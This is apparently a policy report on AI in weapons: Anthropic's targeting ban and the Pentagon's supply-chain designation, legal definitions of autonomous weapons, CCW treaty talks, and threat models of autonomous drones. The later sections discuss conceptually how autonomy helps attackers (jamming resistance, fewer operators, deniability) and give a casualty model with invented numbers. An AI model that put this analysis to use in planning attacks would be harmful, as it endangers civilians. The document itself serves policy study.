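The reliability argument is plausible, but little public evidence tests it directly. The Air Force program that was right about a quarter of the time was a specialized targeting system, not a large language model. Whether a model is reliable enough also depends on where the weapon is used. Even so, the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to use a model to choose targets, because its ability to write good code is no evidence that it can tell soldiers from civilians.

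Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons. Small recognition models can select targets without Claude, Anthropic's model, and drones in Ukraine already select targets this way. Anthropic's ban probably matters more for software that plans attacks and assigns targets to many weapons at once, where a general-purpose model could be much more useful.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk." Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The decision also barred defense contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic had warned that such a label would be unprecedented for an American company, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*.

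Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds, and the results differed. In San Francisco on August 27, Judge Rita Lin found one designation unlawful. Fortune (2026) reports that Lin saw it as punishment for the company's criticism, meant to make "a public example" of Anthropic. She based the ruling on free speech, due process and administrative law, according to MeriTalk, and accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

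On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain unless another court intervenes. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and Fortune expected the government to contest the San Francisco ruling too.

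Neither ruling settled whether a frontier model is fit to select targets. The appeals court's decision does show that a usage policy can do little to constrain a government that will not accept it. The supplier can refuse to sell, but the government can then buy from another supplier or build its own system.

### The criticism that frameworks watch the wrong weapons

The best-known argument against the companies' choice of dangers is *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. They argue that the debate about AI and national security has concentrated on whether models might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In their view, this focus on hypothetical cases has crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, watch people and find targets.

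Khlaaf and colleagues are mainly concerned with commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies train on huge amounts of data. That data includes personal information, which could help an army or an adversary identify and track people. Using such models in military systems also gives attackers new ways to interfere with those systems. The researchers conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI, and personal data, separate from commercial models.

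The companies' best reply is that their frameworks govern the models they make. OpenAI cannot test a recognizer that a Russian workshop trained, and adding "autonomous weapons" to its list would not have changed what happened in Zaporizhzhia. Anthropic also says that its policy is not meant to be comprehensive, and that the company addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

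This is a good answer for the drone but not for military systems that use the companies' own models. Maven's daily capacity for processing targets reportedly grew fivefold after the military added large language models. The US military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict, although, according to Fox News, it says humans make the final decisions. Human approval doesn't remove the danger of bad recommendations, especially if the person has only seconds to check each one.

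Companies can prepare for rare disasters without ignoring how their models are used now. A company could reasonably argue that thousands of deaths from a biological attack would be worse, and that someone has to prepare before one happens. But if it has the staff to test whether its model can help a novice with biology, it can also test how often the model misidentifies a school in the material a targeting analyst would give it.

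Capability thresholds are a poor tool for that second test because they trigger when a model becomes too capable, while a model that helps choose targets can be dangerous because it is not capable enough. Such a model could pass every test in all three frameworks, with no worrying ability in biology or hacking, and still be unfit to recommend an attack. Anthropic's argument against autonomous weapons was about this kind of failure, but its framework had no threshold for it, so the company had to make the argument through a contract.

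Engineers who build nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems have long had to show that the risk of failure is below a level society has agreed to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have replaced this standard with vaguer ones of their own, which makes it easier for armed forces to adopt models that would not meet it. This criticism seems stronger than the claim that worry about biological weapons crowded out other topics, which is hard to prove because nobody knows what policymakers would have discussed otherwise.

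### Whether general-purpose models make guidance software easier to write

The frameworks could still matter for simple weapons if general-purpose models let people with little training produce working guidance software. More groups could then build autonomous weapons, and the companies would have some control over this use of their models.

In at least one known case, a Russian group used Claude to write software for a drone swarm. The group evidently found the model useful, but its members were already developers. Nobody outside the group knows how much longer the work would have taken without Claude, or whether the software performed well.

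OpenAI tests whether its models can provide useful information at each of five stages of creating a biological threat, and whether they can operate relevant tools. It has found that Astra can discover and exploit flaws in well-protected computer systems, which used to take an expert. OpenAI also tests whether models refuse questions about building weapons, but these tests don't measure how much difference a model's help would make.

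No company appears to have published a trial measuring skill uplift for guidance software, meaning how much better people develop it with a model than without one. General programming tests are a weak substitute because a weapon's software has to work with a particular camera, in bad weather and among objects its developers did not expect.

There is reason to expect only modest uplift. Ukrainian companies start from computer-vision models that anyone can download, and the Molniya began as a volunteer project in garages. Often the hardest things to obtain are labeled pictures from the right place, a safe way to test, and explosives, and better programming can't replace any of them. But a small group without a good programmer may never get far enough to need those things, so programming help from an AI model could matter far more to such a group than to an army.

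Researchers could study this without anyone working on a weapon. They could ask two groups of novices to write software for a harmless job, such as counting delivery vans in traffic videos, and give only one group a strong model. The researchers would then compare how many in each group succeeded and how long they took. They should also count false alarms on videos from a town that neither group had seen, because a model that helped more people write recognition software that makes many mistakes would increase the danger to bystanders.

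A large uplift would make the "net new" criterion easier to meet, since OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it becomes possible for a new kind of attacker. The company would still have to decide that the likely harm was severe enough and show that frontier models made the difference, rather than older models that anyone can already download.

When Google DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, it also considers whether another public model already has the same ability with weaker safeguards, in which case its own model adds little risk. Each developer could truthfully conclude that its model barely changed who can write guidance software, even if all their models together had changed it a lot. Anthropic partly allows for this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's share of the total risk is small. That promise would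 cover guidance software only if Anthropic decided to assess it.

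## How weapons law defines autonomy

The EU AI Act leaves lethal force to international law, where governments have long disputed how capable a weapon must be to count as autonomous. Some define autonomous weapons by function, as the Pentagon's directive does. Others have defined them as machines that can understand orders or teach themselves new abilities. Nothing Russia flew over Zaporizhzhia could do either. A treaty that used this stricter definition could ban autonomous weapons without affecting any weapon that armies already use.

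### Definitions that require intelligence

Britain's Ministry of Defence had the best-known strict definition. Its 2011 and 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" that could choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The 2011 version also said that such systems would in effect be self-aware. The ministry called anything simpler "automated."

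A landmine, a Harpy and the Zaporizhzhia drone all fall far short of this definition. The drone could apparently recognize a fuel tank but could not understand why anyone wanted to destroy one. Under the definition, the ministry could truthfully say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from those of other governments. The ministry declined to change it then, but British officials have since described the weapons that worry them in functional terms.

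China gave the United Nations talks a list of five characteristics in 2018. The table applies it to the same three weapons.

| China's 2018 characteristic | Landmine | Harpy | Zaporizhzhia drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | Yes | Yes | Apparently |
| Impossible to stop once started | Usually | Probably | Apparently |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | Yes | No | No |
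| Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No | No, as far as anyone knows |

If a weapon must meet all five criteria, none of the three weapons qualifies. The mine, which cannot recognize anything, comes closest because it is indiscriminate and hard to stop. To qualify, a weapon would have to be able to teach itself new skills and still kill indiscriminately. China also said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under this definition such a ban would have restricted China very little.

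A strict definition is defensible because a treaty that covered ship-defense guns and homing missiles would require armed forces to give up equipment they have relied on for decades, and many would refuse to join. A narrow ban could focus on machines whose behavior nobody can predict. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that thresholds like "full autonomy" exclude most weapons that armies have deployed or soon will deploy. One of their examples, an "influential" definition they do not name, closely matches China's requirement of self-learning.

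Progress in AI has made the British definition of autonomy less far-fetched than it was in 2011. A large language model can arguably follow higher-level intent, so headquarters software that plans attacks might now qualify as autonomous, though the drone that killed three people still would not.

### Definitions by function

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has one of the broadest definitions. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC accepts that mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons under this definition.

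States have worked on their own definition within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts, which any of the 128 member states can attend, adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report's key paragraph describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system." The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

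| Definition | Landmine | Harpy | Zaporizhzhia drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | No | No | No |
| China, 2018 | No | No | No |
| ICRC | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Arguable | Yes | Depends on what its users chose |

The word "identify" makes it unclear whether a landmine meets the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the word back into the draft alongside "select and engage." A mine's pressure switch arguably identifies nothing, but a lawyer could argue that it does a very crude version of what a modern recognizer does, which is compare a reading with a cut-off. The answer matters little because mines have their own treaties.

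The Harpy attacks radars, but it can easily kill their crews. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) counted a system as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its users could also employ it just to destroy objects.

The drone is the hardest to classify. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained before the adoption how the group understood its wording. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they set only a category and the weapon determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

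The people who launched the drone seem to have chosen a gas station and let the software choose which object there to attack. The drone may fall outside the definition if the fuel tanks at one station are a specific group, but it falls inside if its users told it to look for fuel tanks across a district. The Pentagon's directive is similarly unclear about a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the September session argued that the essential question was who determines the target, and objected to draft wording that also referred to the moment of engagement.

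In den Bosch also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. On this reading, a government could not take a weapon out of the definition with a standing order that its users approve every strike. The American Altius would count even under such an order, because it can carry out the whole mission alone.

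The emphasis on capability also widens the definition in ways the delegates may not have intended. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts that the weapon needs in order to work. On that reading, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without the data. The adopted wording requires only that the components operate together. In den Bosch said this conveyed the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, a sensor might find the target for one attack and play no part in the next, so it may be impossible to establish in advance which equipment makes up the weapon system.

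### Legal reviews under Article 36

This matters because new weapons need a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Sari points out that a literal reading of the expert group's text might require states to review sensors and analytical software that are not weapons.

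Article 36 has no minimum size, price or computing power, so it applies to a foam drone as well as a ballistic missile. In that respect it covers simple autonomous weapons much better than any AI law does. But each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Russia is a party, so it should have reviewed the autonomous Molniya, but it has not published a review.

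A learned recognizer also makes the review harder. The reviewer needs to know how often the weapon mistakes civilian objects for targets in the places where the army will use it, and a score on a clean benchmark does not measure that. Retraining the model can quickly change its errors and make the old review out of date. At the September session, Peru's delegate stressed the value of reviewing systems again after substantial modifications, according to a United Nations transcript.

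### What the expert group's text would prohibit and restrict

The text follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Its prohibitions largely repeat limits that already apply to every weapon, such as the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The text does not ban machines from choosing targets, even when the targets are people.

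An earlier draft would also have prohibited states from manufacturing weapons they could not lawfully use. On September 3, In den Bosch removed that paragraph. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall," because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session). Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines all regretted the removal.

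For weapons that remain lawful, the main requirement is "control and human judgment." Delegates chose that phrase because of American objections. At the March session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new phrase because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase does not require constant direct control at every stage of a weapon's use.

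The text also has measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. In the September 3 draft, these included making systems reliable, predictable and traceable, and guarding against unintended software bias and operators' tendency to trust the system too much. Humans would remain accountable for what the weapon did. Chile complained that the draft no longer treated explainability as equal to the other qualities. Explainability is the hardest of these for a neural network to achieve, so the change makes the standard easier to meet for weapons that rely on machine learning.

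Probably none of this would have changed what happened in Zaporizhzhia. Attacking a gas station is already unlawful unless the station has a military role, and even then the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. The text would matter more to a commander who wanted to send a Harpy over a city, who would first have to understand the weapon's likely effects there. For now the text binds nobody, because the group's task was only to list elements of a possible future instrument.

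### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, to decide what to do with the text. The number of countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations had grown from 42 in September 2025, when Brazil spoke on their behalf, to more than 70 by the end of the March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged the final text a sufficient foundation, although it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

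JURIST reports that during the conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

But the CCW works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already governs these weapons. Early on Saturday, November 21, the conference settled on a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterward whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

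Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The new mandate is stronger than the old one because the group will now draft an instrument, not just elements of one. However, the states that blocked treaty negotiations in 2026 will also be able to block a treaty in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

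States that want a treaty have far more support in the UN General Assembly, where countries vote. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)). But such resolutions are not binding, and a majority in the Assembly cannot overrule a state that objects in the Geneva talks.

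### The argument that existing law is enough

Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that Russia sees no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions or bans on weapons that use AI, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia thinks the law of war applies in full to these weapons and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also expects the weapons to reduce the harm war does.

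Turkey joined the September consensus on similar terms. It declared that the word "must" in the text reflects only duties each state already has, and that the group's work should not become a step toward a binding instrument. It also said that nothing in the text restricts legitimate research or obliges anyone to share source code or training data.

This is a good argument, whatever the motives behind it. The law of war places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. A commander who deliberately sends a drone against civilians commits a war crime whether a pilot or a neural network steers it. In Zaporizhzhia, people apparently chose the gas station as the target, so existing law already covers the decision that mattered most. A new treaty would have added nothing if Russia had refused to join it.

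The argument is weaker when nobody intends to hit civilians. A general duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians does not specify how many hours a weapon may search, over how large an area, or how many false alarms are too many. Two armies could set very different limits in good faith, and Austria warned of such a "myriad of national approaches." The ICRC argued in March that the text should go beyond restating the law by clarifying how it applies to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures. Pakistan thought delegates should judge a safeguard by whether it would work against current problems, not by whether its wording already appeared in older treaties.

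### The precedents of mines and cluster munitions

States have already added specific rules to general ones for much simpler weapons. The law of war had long prohibited indiscriminate attacks when the CCW's members added numerical limits to a revised protocol on mines in 1996. At least 90 percent of antipersonnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. These thresholds limit how long a weapon stays dangerous, and an inspector can test them without knowing anything about its intelligence.

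The 1997 mine ban treaty goes further and prohibits antipersonnel mines altogether. Because its definition depends on what sets a mine off, the ban would also cover a mine that used a neural network to recognize soldiers. It does not cover a drone that flies around looking for people, even though the drone does much the same job over a larger area.

Under the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, target recognition can make a weapon lawful. The treaty bans munitions that scatter small explosive submunitions, but exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The BONUS and SMArt 155 artillery shells, which release two submunitions each, fit the exemption. The drafters treated the ability to find a target as a safeguard against scattering explosives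 over a wide area, whereas an AI law with a capability threshold imposes more rules on more capable systems.

Both treaties came from states that had given up on reaching consensus. When the CCW failed to ban mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions a decade later. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants nevertheless fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013, before rising to 19 in 2025. The mine ban was not the only cause of the fall, since some wars also ended. The later rise does not show that the ban failed, because Myanmar, which had the most casualties in 2025, never joined.

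The treaties are now losing members near Russia. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine ban, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal. ThePrint attributes the European withdrawals to Russian threats and mentions them as part of the difficult background to the talks on autonomous weapons.

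These departures suggest that a ban holds only while its members believe they can defend themselves without the weapon. Many governments that signed the mine ban in the 1990s did not expect a large land war. Ukraine and its neighbors now have much stronger reasons to want autonomous drones, so a ban on all such drones would probably lose the support of the countries most likely to use them.

A ban on weapons that target people would be narrower. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December article on the organization's law blog, urges governments to again consider a specific ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons. Such a ban would still permit a Harpy or a drone that attacked only tanks. It might not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, which seems to have been searching for a fuel tank when it killed three people.

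### A definition for weapons that learn

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want separate rules for a smaller group of weapons. They report critics' complaint that the American definition is so broad that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They propose extra oversight for military systems that meet two criteria:

- The system needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse over time or in unfamiliar places.
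- At least one ability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, with or without human oversight.

Their reason is that learned systems fail differently from programmed ones, and testing can add to the problem. Suppose a developer trains a model on many kinds of landscape, then repeatedly tunes and tests it in temperate parts of Europe. The tuning may fit the model so closely to those conditions that it does worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes. The test results would look thorough, and the army would not discover the fault until it used the weapon.

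A landmine uses no machine learning, so it meets neither criterion. The original Harpy, whose simple tracking functions Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider predictable, also meets neither. The Zaporizhzhia drone very probably meets both, because Ukrainian experts found code for the kinds of target it had been trained to attack. The criteria therefore separate the old weapons from the new one, as intended.

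The criteria are also broader than the expert group's definition because they cover software that only advises people. The researchers list Project Maven and Israel's Lavender among their examples. The expert group's definition covers only systems that can attack without an operator's intervention, so it probably excludes software that can only recommend targets, even if the person approving them has just seconds to check. Covering advisory software seems sensible, given how often Maven's early detections were wrong.

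However, the word "necessary" could let a manufacturer argue that the recognizer is an optional extra because its drone can also fly to fixed coordinates. Inspectors would have to examine the software to check, since a neural network and hand-written rules can produce the same outward behavior. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could do this only because the Russians had not encrypted the code.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that earlier regulations already cover older weapons such as the Harpy, which is the same claim Russia makes for all autonomous weapons. But apart from the general law of war, no treaty limits how long or over how large an area a Harpy may search, and the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed that programmed criteria can also misidentify targets. The two criteria would probably work better within a treaty as a trigger for additional testing than as the limit of what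 the treaty covers. Rules on time, area and type of target could then apply to every weapon that selects its own targets, and weapons with learned recognizers would also have to pass tests in the kind of place where users intend to send them.

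## Threat models for simple autonomous weapons

Legal definitions determine which weapons a rule covers. To estimate how much harm those weapons might do, analysts use a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what, on what scale, and what could stop them. A short film presents the best-known threat model for simple autonomous weapons.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released the short film *Slaughterbots* in 2017 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In its story, militaries build tiny drones that carry a small explosive charge and use face recognition to find their victims. Terrorists get hold of the drones, and mass killings follow around the world. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*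 (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research center.

Each drone in the film has to fly, avoid obstacles, recognize a face and get close to it. Narrow software can do each of these, so Russell's argument does not depend on general intelligence. The danger comes from removing the pilot. Kallenborn quotes Russell as saying that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want." An army needs about 10,000 pilots to fly 10,000 piloted drones at once, but if the drones find their own targets, it needs only enough people to launch them.

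Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, replied in December 2017. CNAS (2017), the think tank where he worked, published an extract in which he called the film "very much science fiction." Scharre agreed that the technology exists but objected to four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article that shares his low opinion of the film, lists in full:

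- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defenses exist.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

The film's makers wrote a detailed reply. In an extract from his response published by CNAS (2018), Scharre observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react to it. Nine years of events help somewhat to settle that disagreement.

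| Part of the threat model | In the film | Scharre's view | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Terrorists with military drones | Governments can probably keep such weapons from them | States have used drones that appear to select targets; no well-documented case of terrorists doing so |
| Weapon | Tiny, recognizes faces | Feasible | Larger drones that recognize types of object |
| Scale | Mass killings worldwide | Beyond terrorists' abilities | Armies use small drones in huge numbers, mostly with pilots |
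| Defense | None | Several, including chicken wire | Nets and jammers stop many drones, but civilian casualties have risen |

Scharre was right that defenses exist. Ukraine now hangs miles of netting over its roads, much like the chicken wire he listed. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who expects autonomous drones to become weapons of mass destruction, reports that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets. But armies have to install nets in advance, and Choussat doubts that any defense could cover a whole city. Jamming, which Scharre also lists, works much less well on a drone that doesn't use a radio link.

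He doubted that terrorists would obtain military-grade drones, but thought the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop." The second claim has held up well, since Nvidia's modules keep turning up in Russian weapons despite export bans. However, Russia is a state with factories and trading companies, so its success in getting computers is weak evidence of whether an armed group could build thousands of armed drones.

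### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn took the film's claim about mass destruction more seriously than Scharre did, but applied it to a narrower set of weapons. He defines a swarm as drones that communicate with one another and change their behavior in response. He ‌uses "drones en masse" for large groups that are directed by people or follow prewritten plans. His example of a swarm, the thousand-drone light display at the 2018 Winter Olympics, may not meet his definition, because such displays usually follow prewritten flight paths.

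Kallenborn compared swarms with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by how much harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and how they kill. A swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass almost any threshold for harm, but so would 10,000 of many other weapons. On sparing civilians, he distinguished swarms that people control from armed, fully autonomous ones, which he thought could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers in the near future. Swarms differ from the other weapons in how they kill, because they use ordinary explosives rather than disease, poison or radiation. Kallenborn concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they meet the first two criteria.

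The label "weapon of mass destruction" could have legal and political effects. Treaties on outer space and the seabed ban such weapons there without defining the term, and one researcher found 20 definitions within the US government. The label may also change what voters will support. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 percent of Americans favored military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent said they would if Syria used chemical weapons on its people.

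The weak point in Kallenborn's argument is that it depends on poor target recognition. If software became good enough to separate soldiers from civilians, the same swarm would no longer fit the category, even though its owner could still order it to attack civilians. Recognition has also improved faster than some of his sources expected. He quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wrote in 2012 that machines might manage limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years. Ukrainian software that distinguishes tanks from civilian cars arguably did this in about 13 years, although no software can reliably tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle.

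Events so far also suggest that swarms may be the wrong thing to watch for. The half-dozen drones that flew toward Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were not transmitting, so they probably could not coordinate by radio and would not count as a swarm. *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, an article on the defense news site TWZ, makes the same distinction. Networking drones adds cost, complexity and new weaknesses, while letting each drone choose its own targets is much easier. A thousand drones could kill a great many people without coordinating, and Kallenborn allows for this in passing when he writes that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify.

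### Most drones that kill civilians at short range have a pilot

These weapons have killed very few people, as far as anyone has documented. Short-range drones with pilots have killed far more. The December 2025 edition of United Nations in Ukraine's monthly *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* described the short-range drones harming civilians as "predominantly with first-person-view capacity," which means that somebody was usually watching a live video.

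The toll rose quickly in 2026. The figures for May come from United Nations in Ukraine (2026), those for June from UN News (2026), and those for July from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, a Ukrainian article that reports the UN's count.

| Month in 2026 | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 64 | 539 | 603 |
| June | 89 | 588 | 677 |
| July | 111 | 710 | 821 |

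July's total was the highest for any month since the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and it made up 27 percent of all civilian casualties that month. The three people who died at the Zaporizhzhia gas station would be less than 3 percent of the 111 deaths, if the monitors counted them in this category. The totals could include a few other such cases, because the monitors classify casualties by type of weapon, not by who or what chose the target. Even so, reducing civilian deaths from drones this year would have mainly required dealing with pilots and their commanders.

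This is a serious objection to treating autonomy as the main danger. But the record so far is a poor guide to the future, because armies have kept pilots for reasons that would not restrain every attacker. Choussat explains that a drone on a battlefield has to avoid its own side's troops, see through camouflage and decoys, and hit the weak points of armored vehicles. An attacker who wants to kill indiscriminately can do without most of that. Choussat quotes Ukraine's Azov brigade as saying, "If you don't care about civilians, you can simply hit any target that moves."

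The objection also covers only short-range drones. In May, long-range missiles and drones killed 115 civilians and injured 803, or 45 percent of all casualties. Many of these weapons fly to coordinates that people set before launch, without a pilot or the ability to recognize a target. UN News reports that casualties from long-range weapons were 60 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. These weapons were the main reason that total civilian casualties rose 37 percent, to 1,396 killed and 7,978 injured. Because a city doesn't move, an attacker willing to hit one can do great harm without target recognition.

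### What armed groups have done with drones

Armed groups have used drones for years, and the documented attacks did not need autonomous target selection either. Kallenborn reports that the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul, Iraq. In January 2018, 13 homemade plywood-and-tape drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it stopped all 13 and that no one was injured. A group calling itself the Free Alawite Movement claimed to have destroyed an air-defense launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation.

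The deadliest case may be the attack on a military academy in Homs, Syria, in October 2023. Drones struck after a graduation ceremony, when families were present, and Syria's health minister reported 89 deaths. The government blamed armed groups, and nobody claimed responsibility. The attackers apparently needed to know only where and when a crowd would gather.

In his last reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that armed groups would launch larger attacks with more autonomous drones, and eventually with swarms. He doubted that these attacks would be large enough to justify calling drones weapons of mass destruction. The Homs attack fits his forecast of larger attacks, and his doubt about scale has held so far. No public evidence shows that armed groups have fielded drones that select their own targets.

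### What autonomy would add

If attackers can already kill so many people with weapons that are piloted or sent to fixed coordinates, autonomy matters only for what it adds. It helps an attacker in at least four ways, each with limits.

An autonomous drone resists jamming because it can do without a radio link. This also adds range, and TWZ points out that such a drone could hunt moving targets hundreds of miles away, where a cheap piloted drone cannot go. Piloted drones can also avoid jamming by trailing a fiber-optic cable, which lets them reach about 40 kilometers, according to Choussat.

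The largest change is probably that one person can use more weapons. Kallenborn treats the operator as a bottleneck, because people can follow only so many video feeds and respond more slowly when overloaded. He cites a 2017 RAND study in which about a third of the Air Force drone operators in focus groups showed signs of burnout. He considers it infeasible to have an operator for each attack drone in a swarm of tens of thousands of drones.

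A middle course is to let drones find targets and have people approve each attack. Suppose that checking a target properly takes 30 seconds, and that 1,000 drones each find one within the same ten minutes. The checks would take 500 minutes of work, so 50 people could do them in time. That is far fewer than 1,000 pilots, but the attacker would still need 50 trained people and a working radio link to every drone. An attacker who doesn't care about mistakes can skip the check and do without the people and the links.

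Autonomy also reduces the skill an attacker needs, because software does more of the pilot's job than it does with terminal guidance. However, someone still has to write or obtain that software.

Finally, an attack without an operator is easier to deny. Defenders cannot trace a radio signal back to whoever launched the weapon, and a government could blame faulty software for a strike on civilians. But wreckage can reveal a great deal, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, and Kallenborn thinks swarms are too conspicuous to appeal to attackers who want to hide their role.

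However, the attacker can no longer call off a strike, and the weapon usually hits less accurately than one flown by a good pilot. Whether autonomy increases total harm depends on how these gains and losses combine.

### A simple model of harm

A rough model multiplies four terms:

expected harm = weapons launched × chance of arrival × chance of striking people × casualties per strike

"People" here means those the threat model is supposed to protect, usually civilians. The numbers in the next table are all invented and describe what a team of ten could do in a day against people it intends to harm.

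| Case | Launched | Chance of arrival | Chance of striking people | Casualties per strike | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 100 | 30% | 50% | 2 | 30 |
| Autonomous, poor recognition | 100 | 60% | 10% | 2 | 12 |
| Autonomous, recognition as good as a pilot's | 100 | 60% | 50% | 2 | 60 |
| Autonomous, poor recognition, more drones | 1,000 | 60% | 10% | 2 | 120 |

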